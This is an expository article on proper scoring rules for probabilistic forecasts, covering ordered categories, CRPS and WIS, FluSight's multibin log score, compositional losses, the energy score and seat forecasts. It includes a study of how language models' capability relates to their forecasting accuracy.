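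When a question has thousands of possible answers, a single result tells you little about a forecaster's skill, even under a strictly proper score. Chen and colleagues published forecasts for the 2026 Nobel Prizes before the announcements and scored each list of candidates by its summed squared errors, giving anyone unlisted a probability of zero. Lower scores are better. The physics prize went to Francis Halzen, and an empty list would have scored 1.0, better than every forecaster. The language model Fable 5.1 came closest with 1.064. Branchus scored 1.130, although it was the only forecaster to list Halzen, at 1% in one of three runs. Even a forecaster who correctly gives five people a 10% chance each, with the other half spread thinly over people too numerous to list, expects to score about 0.95, only slightly better than an empty list.

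### Ordered categories and single numbers

Neither the Brier score nor the log score depends on the order of the months. Suppose two forecasters each give January a probability of 0.3, and the peak comes in January. The first gives February 0.6 and March 0.1, while the second gives February 0.1 and March 0.6. Both get a Brier score of 0.86 and a log score of −1.20, even though the first forecast was closer to the truth.

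The ranked probability score (RPS) gives the two forecasters different losses. It turns the question into a series of yes/no questions, one for each cut-off, and adds up their Brier losses. Here the questions are whether the peak comes by the end of January and whether it comes by the end of February, and the answer to both was yes. The first forecaster gave probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9, for a loss of 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.50. The second gave 0.3 and 0.4, for a loss of 0.49 + 0.36 = 0.85. The RPS is strictly proper because the Brier score is strictly proper for each yes/no question and the cut-off probabilities together determine the whole distribution.

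For a single number, such as a count of cases or an inflation rate, every value is a possible cut-off and the sum becomes an integral. This is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz,

where F(z) is the reported probability that the outcome will be at most z, y is the outcome, and the bracketed term is 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. An equivalent formula uses distances:

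CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent random draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance from the forecast to the outcome. The second gives back half the average distance between two draws, so that a forecaster doesn't lose by admitting uncertainty. Without it the score would be improper. Numbering the months 1 to 3, the expected average distance is 0.75 for the honest flu forecast and only 0.5 for certainty in February. With the second term, the expected losses are 0.375 and 0.5, the same as under the RPS. If the forecast is a single number, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error. (Replacing the numbers with vectors gives the energy score, used for forecasts of shares.)

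Forecasters often submit a few quantiles instead of a full distribution. The outcome has a 90% chance of being at or below the 90% quantile. The pinball loss for this quantile is 0.9 for each unit by which the outcome exceeds it and 0.1 for each unit by which the outcome falls short, so reporting the true 90% quantile minimizes the expected loss. Averaging such losses over several quantiles approximates the CRPS up to a constant factor. The weighted interval score (WIS), which EvoForesight uses for numerical questions, is a version of this average written in terms of intervals. Each interval's score is its width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten times the distance between the outcome and the nearest end of the interval. The WIS is proper, but it gives the same score to all distributions that share the submitted quantiles.

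### Should a near miss earn credit?

A score is *local* if it depends only on the probability given to what happened. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) cites the result that the log score is, up to rescaling, the only smooth, proper, local score for continuous outcomes. The Brier score isn't local, because it also depends on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability among the other outcomes. It ignores how close those outcomes are to the one that happened, while the ranked probability score (RPS) and its continuous version (CRPS) give credit for probability placed nearby.

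Du argues that this credit can produce perverse rankings. Suppose one forecaster gives January and March probability 0.5 each and February zero, while another gives February 0.2 and March 0.8. If the peak comes in February, the first forecaster gets the better (lower) RPS, 0.50 against 0.64, despite having ruled February out. The log score would give the first forecaster an infinite penalty. For a similar reason, a forecast gets its best CRPS when the outcome lands on its median, however little probability it placed there.

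Such results don't make the CRPS improper, because a forecaster who believes the peak has a 0.2 chance of falling in February and a 0.8 chance of falling in March still expects the best score from reporting those probabilities. The choice of score depends on what the forecast is for. A hospital planning its staffing loses less if the predicted peak is off by one month than by two, while someone betting on the exact month gets nothing for being close.

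Du also compares how the two kinds of score rank imperfect forecasters when outcomes come from a standard normal distribution. If one forecaster's spread is twice as wide as it should be and another's is half as wide, the excess log loss is 0.32 for the wide forecast and 0.81 for the narrow one. The excess CRPS is 0.092 for the wide forecast and 0.046 for the narrow one, so the two scores rank the forecasters in opposite orders. CRPS also depends on the units. For any given outcome, converting case counts to logarithms changes every forecaster's log score by the same amount, but it can reverse a ranking by CRPS.

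### The flu contests' near-miss score

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran contests called FluSight, in which teams forecast features of each flu season. The organizers changed the log score to credit forecasts that were close enough to be useful. *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* defines that season's score as the logarithm of the total probability on the correct bin and one bin on each side. If the season peaked in week 10, all the probability on weeks 9 to 11 counted. Later contests kept this window for timing but used five bins on each side for the level of illness, which covered everything within half a percentage point.

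This "multibin" log score is improper. The table gives the expected scores for the flu example, where the window is one month on each side.

| Score | Honest report (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) | Certain of February |
|---|---|---|
| Brier (loss) | 0.625 | 1 |
| Log (reward) | −1.04 | minus infinity |
| RPS (loss) | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Average distance (loss) | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Multibin log (reward) | −0.144 | 0 |

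A forecaster who puts all their probability on February gets a perfect multibin score whatever happens, because January and March are both neighbours. *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (Bracher, 2021), which follows up a 2019 letter, shows that, in general, the multibin score equals, apart from a constant, the ordinary log score of a blurred forecast, in which each bin's probability is spread evenly over that bin and its neighbours. Forecasters therefore do best by submitting a forecast sharper than their real belief, chosen so that the blurring brings it as close as possible to that belief.

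If a forecaster believes the peak has a 1/3 chance of falling in week 4 and a 1/6 chance for each of weeks 2, 3, 5 and 6, the report with the highest expected score puts 50% on week 3, 50% on week 5 and nothing on week 4, even though week 4 is the most likely. Its expected score is −0.462, compared with −0.637 for the honest report.

Bracher then applied the strategy to real forecasts that a Los Alamos team submitted for the 2016/17 season. The altered forecasts scored better on all seven targets. For illness levels one week ahead, the average score rose from −0.30 to −0.19, which means the typical (geometric mean) probability inside the window rose from 74% to 83%. For the peak level, the average score rose only from −0.62 to −0.59. Many of the altered forecasts were rows of spikes with gaps between them, which Bracher thought unlikely to help public health experts.

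Bracher strongly doubted that any team had gamed the score deliberately, but pointed out that a team could do so unknowingly by tuning its model to score best on past seasons. One way to avoid this is to tune on a different score. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* used the ordinary log score to choose the weights for its combined forecast.

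FluSight switched to the ordinary single-bin log score in 2019/20, with a floor of −10, according to *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*. The floor makes the score slightly improper, because a bin with a probability below about 0.00005 already scores −10, so a forecaster can cut that probability to zero without lowering the bin's score and move it to other bins. The contests later moved to forecasts of hospital admissions, which *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* graded by WIS. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* used WIS for seasons up to 2024–25. The WIS gives credit for near misses, as the CDC had wanted, without rewarding false certainty.

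### What a single threshold misses

Another way to score a forecast of a number is to choose a threshold, such as 1,000 cases, and apply the Brier score to the probability of exceeding it. Benchmarks for language models commonly do this. The score is strictly proper for that one probability, but all distributions with the same chance of exceeding 1,000 score equally, whether they stop at 2,000 or run to two million.

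In May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), a study of how much this matters. The researchers tested 29 language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. They ranked the models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and checked whether more capable models forecast better. A rank correlation of +1 would mean that more capable models always forecast better, and −1 that they always forecast worse.

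The first test used games of Freeciv, an empire-building strategy game, played by computer opponents. Each model read a report on a game in progress and forecast quantities such as a civilization's treasury or population, giving five quantiles. The correlation between capability and CRPS performance was +0.67 at the shortest horizon but −0.42 at the longest, where more capable models tended to do worse. On matching yes/no questions scored with the Brier score, the correlation was +0.45.

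The difference wasn't due to the wording of the questions. When Merrill and colleagues turned the quantile forecasts into probabilities of exceeding a threshold, the correlation for the four quantities prone to decline was +0.50 under Brier and −0.51 under CRPS. This can happen because the CRPS adds up small losses over a very long range. Suppose there turn out to be 1,000 cases, and a model had given a 10% chance to more than a million. At every threshold in between, its Brier loss is at least 0.1² = 0.01, which is hardly noticeable on a single question. Added up over 999,000 units, that makes a CRPS loss of at least 9,990.

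This overshooting came from extrapolating growth. On 50 simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until an intervention stopped them, the correlation under CRPS was −0.62. On series that grew linearly and then crashed, it was +0.61. Correlations were also negative for COVID-19 (−0.54), US house prices before the 2008 crash (−0.67) and hyperinflations (−0.59), but the researchers had chosen these cases because the growth ended. A fairer real-world test used 1,339 measles seasons in US states from 1928 to 1962, which were not selected for how they ended. The correlation was +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead and −0.41 for forecasts twenty weeks ahead. It did not reverse for influenza, which grew less explosively.

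A comparison of Llama 3.1 models suggests that size and post-training (later training to follow instructions) both contribute to the poor forecasts. On simulated epidemics 210 steps ahead, post-training made the CRPS at least ten times worse on 41% of series for the 70-billion-parameter model and 63% for the 405-billion-parameter one. It never made the CRPS that much worse on straight-line growth without a crash. Ignorance of history doesn't seem to be the cause, since four models asked about the hyperinflations identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. While forecasting Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilize them, but its median forecast still followed the trend and was about seven million times too high.

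That forecast is bad in any units, but the measles result is less clear-cut. At 16 weeks, an average of only 21% of outcomes fell below the models' 90% quantiles, instead of the expected 90%. Most models' upper quantiles were too low, but those of more capable models were closer to correct. More capable models also had better Brier scores at all nine thresholds tried, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes. Their poor CRPS came from very large overestimates in raw case counts, and the ranking might be different on a logarithmic scale. The correlations are also imprecise, with a 95% interval for the main Freeciv result from −0.72 to −0.02.

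Merrill and colleagues recommend adding the CRPS, the log score or Brier scores at high thresholds. The measles result implies that the Brier thresholds would have to be well above the usual outcomes. The log score would also miss part of the problem because it is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome. If a model puts 10% of its probability too high, its log score is the same whether that 10% is at twice the outcome or a million times it.

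### Outcomes linked in a network

Some outcomes are closer to each other than others but can't be placed in a single order. The possible sources of an epidemic are people linked by contacts, and the possible labels for a photograph belong to a tree of categories. Researchers often score such forecasts by the number of links between the top choice and the truth. Hilfiker and colleagues show that this score is improper. Suppose three people are linked in a row, and their probabilities of being the source are 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35. A forecaster who names the first person, who is the most likely source, has an expected distance of 0.95, but can reduce it to 0.75 by naming the middle person, who is the least likely.

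In November 2026 they proposed two strictly proper replacements. The *Resistance score* has the same form as the CRPS: the average distance from forecast to truth, minus half the average distance between two draws from the forecast. It measures distance as electrical resistance, treating each link as a resistor of one unit, so two people connected by several routes count as closer. Measuring distance by counting links would sometimes reward dishonest reports. Suppose two hubs are each linked to the same three people and to nobody else, and a forecaster believes all five are equally likely. If distance were counted in links, the forecaster could improve its expected score by shifting probability towards the hubs.

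The Resistance score equals the many-option Brier score, up to a constant factor, when every option is linked to every other, and it equals the RPS when the options form a line. The Resistance score is strictly proper whenever the network is connected. But on large, dense networks, resistance depends mostly on how many links each option has, and it is unclear how much the score still reflects the wider structure. The *Diffusion score* is meant for such cases. It starts as the Brier score and puts more weight on choosing the right cluster as an adjustable setting is raised.

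Hilfiker and colleagues tested the Resistance score on ten image classifiers and 50,000 photographs. For one photograph of a tabby cat, one classifier gave "tabby" a probability of 0.585, while another gave it 0.308 and gave "tiger cat" a higher probability. The first had a much better Brier score. The second put 83% of its probability on cats of some kind, compared with 70% for the first, and got the better Resistance score. Over all the photographs, though, the Resistance score ranked the classifiers almost exactly as top-1 error did, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

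## How can forecasts of shares that sum to one be scored?

Suppose a forecaster reports (0.7, 0.3) for an election between two parties. If these numbers are each party's probability of winning, the outcome will be (1, 0) or (0, 1), but if they are predicted vote shares, it will be something like (0.66, 0.34). Statisticians call an outcome made up of shares a composition. Other examples are energy mixes, household budgets and market shares.

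A list of probabilities and a list of shares can both sum to one, so the same code will accept either, but they contain different information. Probabilities of exclusive events describe everything the forecaster believes about the question. A list of shares is a single guess at the outcome, like naming one temperature for tomorrow, and leaves out how wrong the guess might be. A forecaster of shares can therefore submit either one list or a full probability distribution over possible lists, and the two need different scores.

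### One composition as the forecast

Suppose a forecaster believes that next year's split between two energy sources is equally likely to be (0.9, 0.1) or (0.5, 0.5). No single set of shares expresses that belief, so the forecaster has to summarize it, and the best summary depends on the loss function used to score the forecast.

Squared loss is the sum of the squared errors on the shares. The mean, (0.70, 0.30), is the report with the lowest expected loss, 0.080, compared with 0.085 for (0.75, 0.25).

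Many researchers instead use log-ratio distance, which goes back to work by the statistician John Aitchison in 1982. It is the ordinary distance between two lists of shares after each share is replaced by its logarithm minus the average logarithm in its list. Under squared log-ratio distance, the report with the lowest expected loss is the normalized geometric mean. Here the geometric means are √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.67 and √(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.22, and rescaling them to sum to one gives (0.75, 0.25). The expected loss of this report is 0.603, compared with 0.635 for the arithmetic mean. *A data-based power transformation for compositional data* (2011) gives both results in general form.

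Either answer can be honest, but a reader can easily mistake one for the other. If the two sources together always produce 100 units, the first will produce 70 on average. A planner who reads 0.75 as an expected share will expect 75 units from it, which is five too many.

Summed absolute error is another common choice. Forecasters minimize its expected value by reporting the median of each share, but these medians may not sum to one. For example, if the outcomes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) are equally likely, every share has a median of 0.3, so the medians sum to 0.9.

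### Which losses ask for which summary

A loss is *consistent* for a summary of a forecaster's belief, such as the mean, if reporting that summary gives the lowest expected loss whatever the forecaster believes. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (Navas, 2026) works out which losses are consistent for several kinds of average composition.

The argument starts from ordinary numbers, where the error is the outcome minus the report and the mean is the report at which the average error is zero. The error can also be seen as the step that leads in a straight line from the report to the outcome. For compositions, there is more than one reasonable idea of a straight line, and each has its own error and its own average:

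- If lines are straight in the shares themselves, the average is the ordinary mean.
- If they are straight in the logarithms of the shares, it is the normalized geometric mean.
- Taking the square root of every share places each composition on a sphere, because the squares of the new coordinates sum to one. The shortest path between two points is then an arc, and the average is the Fréchet mean, the point with the smallest expected squared distance to the outcome. The distance along the arc, up to a constant factor, is known as the Fisher-Rao distance.

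For the mean, the consistent losses come from convex functions, by nearly the same construction that produces proper scores. Take a strictly convex function ψ of the shares and draw its tangent at the report q. The loss for an outcome x is the gap between the function and that tangent at x:

D(x, q) = ψ(x) − ψ(q) − ∇ψ(q)·(x − q).

If the belief has mean μ, the expected loss is the expected value of D(x, μ), which does not depend on the report q, plus D(μ, q), which is zero only when q = μ. Squared loss comes from ψ = Σpᵢ², and the Kullback-Leibler loss, Σxᵢ log(xᵢ/qᵢ), comes from ψ = Σpᵢ log pᵢ. The same construction applied to log-ratios gives losses that are consistent for the geometric mean, including the Kullback-Leibler loss with its arguments swapped, Σqᵢ log(qᵢ/xᵢ). Putting the report and the outcome in the wrong order in code therefore changes the best report from (0.70, 0.30) to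 (0.75, 0.25).

| Loss | Summary it asks for | Best report in the example | If an outcome share is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared difference in shares | Mean | (0.70, 0.30) | Works |
| Kullback-Leibler, outcome first | Mean | (0.70, 0.30) | Works if every reported share is positive |
| Squared log-ratio distance | Normalized geometric mean | (0.75, 0.25) | Infinite |
| Squared Fisher-Rao distance | Fréchet mean | (0.72, 0.28) | Works |

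The Fréchet mean allows far less choice of loss. With three or more categories, its only smooth consistent loss is the squared Fisher-Rao distance, apart from rescaling and adding terms that depend only on the outcome. Navas also considers a continuous family of geometries that runs from straight lines in shares, through Fisher-Rao, to straight lines in logarithms. Each geometry between the two ends has its own average, but with three or more categories, only the Fisher-Rao average has a smooth consistent loss.

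A loss is like a landscape over all possible reports, where height is the size of the loss. The average error at each report determines the slope there, except for some stretching or turning that may depend on the report but not on the outcome. In the two straight-line geometries, many patterns of stretching give slopes that fit together into a landscape. In a curved geometry, the only candidate is the same stretching everywhere. This works for Fisher-Rao, but in the other curved geometries no landscape fits the slopes, because following them around a closed loop would lead back to the starting point at a different height. An analyst can still calculate the average in those geometries from data, by finding the report at which the errors cancel, but can't use a smooth loss to reward a forecaster for reporting it. Whether a less smooth loss could do so is an open question.

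Even when reporting the right summary minimizes a forecaster's expected loss, the loss may not settle which of two imperfect forecasters is better. In Navas's example, the true mean is (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), and each of two forecasters reports its own wrong composition every time. The last two columns show how much worse each does than a forecaster who reports the mean.

| Report | Excess squared loss | Excess Kullback-Leibler loss |
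|---|---|---|
| (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) | 0.0150 | 0.0367 |
| (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) | 0.0096 | 0.0843 |

The second forecaster scores better under squared loss because its errors are smaller in percentage points. The first scores better under the Kullback-Leibler loss, which divides each squared error by roughly the size of the share and so heavily penalizes reporting 2% for a category that averages 10%. With at least three categories, any two consistent losses for the Fréchet mean rank forecasters the same way because the losses are equivalent. That is an advantage, but the Fréchet mean has no everyday meaning comparable to "the average share".

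### Zero shares

Log-ratio loss can't compare forecasters who report positive shares if even one actual share is zero, as when a country burns no coal in a month or a party wins no votes in a district. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so all of these forecasters get an infinite loss.

A common workaround is to replace zeros with a small positive number, but the choice of number can determine the best report. Suppose the outcome is equally likely to be (0.9, 0.1) or (1, 0), so the mean of the second share is 5%. If the analyst replaces the zero with 0.001, the report that minimizes expected squared log-ratio distance has a second share of 1.0%. If the replacement is 0.000001, that share falls to 0.03%. The first share barely changes, but the second depends mostly on the replacement.

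Questions about exclusive events are the extreme case of shares, because the option that happened gets a one and every other option gets a zero. The mean of such outcomes is the list of probabilities. Squared loss then becomes the Brier score, and the Kullback-Leibler loss becomes the log score with its sign flipped, so these two losses are safe for both kinds of question. The other losses are not. Under squared Fisher-Rao distance, for example, a forecaster who believes that an event has a 0.7 chance does best by reporting 0.79. A designer who borrows a loss from work on shares can make a probability question improper without noticing.

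### The case for log-ratios

Log-ratio distance has advantages when proportions matter more than percentage points. In *Compositional Synthetic Controls*, Boussim (2026) argues for it in the related problem of averaging comparable states to estimate what would have happened to a state's budget without some policy. One example compares three regional economies by their shares of services, industry and agriculture, which are (82.5%, 15%, 2.5%) in region A, (72.5%, 25%, 2.5%) in region B and (92.5%, 5%, 2.5%) in region C. In ordinary distance, B and C are equally far from A. But services are 5.5 times as large as industry in A, 2.9 times in B and 18.5 times in C, so B is much closer to A by ratio.

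Log-ratio distances also stay the same when a shock multiplies everyone's odds by the same factors. For example, if a fall in the price of solar panels doubles the odds of solar against every other source in all regions, the log-ratio distances between regions do not change, but ordinary distances generally do. If the shares come from many people choosing among options according to a standard model of choice, differences in log-ratios correspond to differences in how attractive the options are.

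Using log-ratios instead of raw shares can change a study's conclusion. When New York cut state aid to schools in its 2010–11 budget, the mix of federal, state and local funding shifted. A test for an effect of the cut gave a p-value of 0.040 with log-ratios and 0.140 with raw shares. State and local funding each made up about 46% of the total and dominated the comparison in raw shares, while the log-ratio version also required matching the 7% that came from the federal government.

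Boussim concludes that log-ratios should be the default for economic models of compositions, but in the paper's simulations neither log-ratios nor raw shares were always more accurate. Log-ratios had errors about 2% to 6% smaller when relative incentives determined the shares. When shares were instead sums of common factors, raw shares had errors 7% to 12% smaller, even when measured by log-ratio distance.

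The choice of score depends mainly on which errors matter more to the user. With two categories, reporting 2% for a share that turns out to be 1% has about the same log-ratio loss as reporting 57% for one that turns out to be 40%. That might suit an ecologist tracking a rare species, but would hardly suit a grid operator, who has far more missing power to replace in the second case. Another advantage of the ordinary mean is that merging categories adds their means. If (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) are equally likely, the ordinary mean gives the first category 0.50 whether or not the other two are merged, while the normalized geometric mean gives it 0.52 before merging and 0.50 after. If a category is dropped instead and the remaining shares are rescaled, the geometric mean keeps the ratios among them, while the ordinary mean may not. Navas sees no preferred way to use the data to choose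 between geometries.

### Scoring a full distribution

A forecaster who submits a full distribution doesn't have to choose a summary. In practice the report is usually a large set of simulated compositions, or draws, each of which sums to one. The standard score for such a report is the energy score, a loss that extends the CRPS from single numbers to vectors:

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖.

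Here F is the reported distribution, y is the outcome, X and X′ are independent draws from F, and ‖·‖ is ordinary distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. The two terms work as they do in the CRPS, and *Energy-Tweedie* (2025) notes that together they make an honest report score best on average. For the forecaster who thinks (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) are equally likely, reporting that belief has an expected energy score of 0.141. Reporting the mean, (0.70, 0.30), with certainty doubles the expected score to 0.283.

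The energy score is strictly proper, which can be explained using the CRPS. A forecast of the whole composition implies a forecast of any weighted total of the shares, such as wind minus solar, and that forecast has its own CRPS. The ordinary distance between two compositions is proportional to the average absolute difference in these totals, taken over all directions for the weights. The energy score is therefore proportional to the average CRPS over all the totals. The distributions of all the totals together determine the distribution of the composition, so a false report has the wrong distribution for at least some totals, and the CRPS penalizes each of those errors. Waghmare and Ziegel prove the same result by breaking distributions into waves.

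Averaging the second term over all pairs of draws includes the distance from each draw to itself, which is zero. This matters when there are few draws. With five random draws, it cuts the credit for uncertainty by a fifth and so favors forecasts that are too narrow. Waghmare and Ziegel give a version that leaves out those pairs and avoids this bias.

Researchers disagree about how well the energy score detects errors in dependence, meaning how quantities move together. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, cite simulations in which the score responded more to errors in the mean than to errors in spread or dependence, and became less discriminating as the number of variables grew. Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, found that it detected wrong dependence comparatively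 well. They argue that the size of a change in score means little unless one also tests whether the change stands out from the noise between forecasts. A small but steady difference can be convincing with enough questions, though a few dozen may be too few to detect it.

The variogram score is an alternative that targets dependence by comparing the predicted and actual gaps between every pair of quantities. It is proper but not strictly proper. It cannot detect a forecast that is too high by the same amount everywhere. Forecasts of shares cannot have this error, because the shares would no longer sum to one, but the score can still miss other errors in them.

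The energy score also works with log-ratios. Pic and colleagues prove that a strictly proper score stays strictly proper if forecast and outcome are first put through the same one-to-one transformation, and taking log-ratios is such a transformation when no share is zero. So when the forecast is a full distribution, choosing between shares and log-ratios changes which errors are penalized most, but forecasters still do best by reporting what they believe.

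### The US energy mix

Katz and Maierhofer (2025), in *Forecasting the U.S. Renewable-Energy Mix*, show how easily a score for shares can fail to measure what it should. They forecast the monthly shares of seven renewable sources, including hydro, wind and solar, up to a year ahead from 61 starting dates. Their main model uses the Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for shares that sum to one. They compare it with a Gaussian model of log-ratios and two simple rules, one of which copies the shares from a year earlier.

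Their main score, which they call the CRPS, has the form of the energy score but replaces ordinary distance with the sum of the absolute differences in the shares. That sum has one term for each of the seven sources, so the score equals the sum of seven CRPSs, one per source. It therefore covers only thresholds on one share at a time, although they describe it as covering "all threshold events inside the simplex", the set of all compositions.

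A smaller example shows what this misses. Suppose two forecasters each consider three mixes of wind, solar and hydro equally likely:

- first forecaster: (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), (0.2, 0.5, 0.3);
- second forecaster: (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), (0.2, 0.3, 0.5).

The two forecasters have no mix in common. The first gives wind a 2/3 chance of having a larger share than solar, and the second gives it a 1/3 chance. But both give each source equal chances of a share of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.5, so their summed CRPS is the same whatever the outcome. If the first forecaster is right, the expected energy score is 0.125 for the first and 0.158 for the second.

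The summed CRPS is proper, so a forecaster can't gain by misreporting, but also has no reason to report honestly how the sources move together. Waghmare and Ziegel state a general result that implies that this version is strictly proper, but the example above is a counterexample. Using ordinary distance instead, or raising the summed difference to a power below one before averaging, makes the score strictly proper.

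The paper's results are still good evidence that the Dirichlet model forecast the individual shares better than the log-ratio model did. The Dirichlet model's summed CRPS was 27% lower one month ahead and 21% lower twelve months ahead.

The paper's second measure has a more serious problem. It averages each model's draws to get a mean composition, then measures the log-ratio distance from that mean to the outcome. Katz and Maierhofer call this a proper scoring rule too, but a forecaster could improve its expected result by submitting a distribution with a false mean. The paper averages the distance without squaring it, so the expected distance is smallest when the log-ratios of the submitted mean match a kind of median of the outcome's log-ratios. If the distance were squared, the best mean to submit would be the normalized geometric mean, which also differs from the ordinary mean.

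On this measure, the Dirichlet model did slightly better than the log-ratio model at first but worse from the seventh month on. At twelve months its error was 0.162, against 0.141 for the log-ratio model and 0.148 for copying last year's shares. Part of that gap may come from the measure. The Dirichlet model's 90% intervals contained 98.5% of outcomes at twelve months, so its distributions were too wide, and the mean and the geometric mean usually differ more when a distribution is wide. Copying last year's shares involves no averaging, so it avoids this problem. Recalculating the errors from a center of each model's log-ratios would show how much of the gap comes from the measure.

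In a later paper on Airbnb booking data, *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention*, Katz (2026) uses an energy score based on log-ratio distance, which fixes the first problem. Katz notes that the average log-ratios of a Dirichlet forecast generally differ from the log-ratios of its mean, but still measures point accuracy by the log-ratio distance from that mean.

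## What changes when outcomes or reports must be whole numbers?

Seats in a parliament, like shares, add up to a fixed total, but they must also be whole numbers. A party can win four or five of ten seats, but not 4.6. Strictly proper scores still exist when outcomes are restricted this way. Reports can be restricted too, as when a contest asks for whole seats or a website accepts only whole percentages. A forecaster may then have to report something other than its belief, and the choice of score affects which report is best.

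### Forecasting the whole parliament

Three parties can divide ten seats in 66 ways. Exactly one of these will happen, so a forecaster can treat them as 66 separate options and give each a probability. By the general theory, the log score and the many-option Brier score are strictly proper for any finite list of options, including this one. Published work on seat forecasts offers little guidance on scoring such a distribution, and *Evaluating District-based Election Surveys with Synthetic Dirichlet Likelihood* (2023) notes that relatively few works even predict the seats of several parties.

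A forecaster can easily waste probability on results that aren't on the list. Statisticians often model counts with the Poisson distribution, which allows any whole number from zero up. If a forecaster gives each party an independent Poisson distribution, with means that add up to ten, the total also has a Poisson distribution with mean ten. The chance that it equals ten is

e⁻¹⁰ · 10¹⁰/10! = 0.125.

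The other 87.5% of the probability is on parliaments with the wrong number of seats, such as nine or twelve. The forecaster can correct this by conditioning on the total, which means dropping the impossible results and dividing the probability of each remaining one by 0.125. This makes the probability of the actual result eight times larger, so the log score rises by 2.08 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) whatever the result. With 343 seats, the size of Canada's House of Commons, only about 2% of the probability is on the right total, and the gain is 3.84 nats.

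The conditioned forecast is a multinomial distribution, which treats each seat as a separate random draw and gives each party the same chance in every seat. For a party expected to win five of the ten seats, the standard deviation falls from 2.24 seats to 1.58. That may be too narrow for a real election, because a national swing moves many seats at once. A forecaster who expects such swings should report a wider distribution that still puts all its probability on totals of ten.

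Five parties can divide the 343 seats of a larger parliament in about 594 million ways, too many to list, so forecasters submit simulated results instead. Held and Meyer (2018), in *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data*, warn that the log score of a count forecast is infinitely bad if the observed count never appears among the simulations. With so many possible results, nearly every forecaster's simulations will miss the actual one. One of their remedies works if each simulation first draws the parties' strengths and then draws seats from them. Instead of counting matches, the scorer calculates the probability of the actual result under each set of strengths and averages these probabilities. The alternative is the energy score, which needs only the simulated results and is strictly proper for whole-number vectors too.

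### Counts with a total that nobody knows yet

Epidemiologists face a problem similar to the seat problem. In the US SARS-CoV-2 Variant Nowcast Hub, teams estimate each variant's share of COVID-19 infections for each state and day. Nobody observes those shares. Laboratories sequence a small number of samples, and if they sequence three on some day, a variant's share of the samples can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The teams don't know the number of samples when they submit their estimates, and epidemiologists have little interest in having them predict it.

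*Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues, 2026) describes the Hub's solution. Each team submits 100 simulated sets of shares. Ninety days later, when nearly all the samples have been reported, the Hub looks up the total number of samples for each state and day. It then draws 100 multinomial count vectors with that total from each set of shares, and uses the energy score to compare the resulting 10,000 vectors with the actual counts. For teams that submit only one set of shares, it uses a version of the Brier score. *Comparison of probabilistic nowcasts and forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant proportions* (2026) follows the Hub in using the energy score for distributions and the Brier score for their means.

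As MacArthur and colleagues note, this procedure rewards honest forecasts of the counts, which isn't quite the same as honest forecasts of the shares. They advise a team to widen its distribution of shares if it expects more variation than the multinomial allows, and suggest that a team may want to shift its shares to match the data if it thinks the data underrepresent some variants.

Small totals also hide differences between reports. One team might be sure that two variants each cause half of infections, while another thinks it equally likely that the first variant causes all of them or none. If the laboratories sequence one sample, both teams give it a 50% chance of being the first variant, so they get the same score. Two samples can distinguish them, because the second team is certain that both will match and the first gives that a 50% chance. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the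 number of sequences ranged from 9,220 in California to one each in Idaho, Maine and Nebraska, so the scores are a very weak test of the uncertainty that teams reported for the smallest states. The energy score also grows with the counts, so days with many samples get more weight in a plain average.

Another problem arises when part of the count is already public. Suppose that four of a day's eventual ten samples are in, all of them variant A, and a team still believes that A causes half of infections. It expects three more among the remaining six, for a total of seven, so the report with the best expected Brier score is 70% rather than the 50% it believes. The Hub removes this incentive by scoring only the days with no data at the time of submission, which excludes under 10% of the days it could have scored.

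### Scoring one party at a time

In practice, people usually forecast and score each party's seats separately. Metaculus' *How many seats in the Canadian House of Commons will these parties* (2025) had a separate result for each party, with 169 seats for the Liberals, 144 for the Conservatives and 22 for the Bloc Québécois. Metaculus used the same format in a tournament for AI forecasters. *Bayesian forecasting of electoral outcomes with new parties' competition* (2016), on elections in Spain, measures the error in its seat forecasts for each party.

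Adding up proper scores for the parts of a forecast gives a proper score for the whole. For the combined score to be strictly proper, each part's score must be strictly proper and the parts together must determine the full distribution (Dawid and Musio, 2014, *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*). Separate forecasts for each party don't determine the full distribution, even when everyone knows the total.

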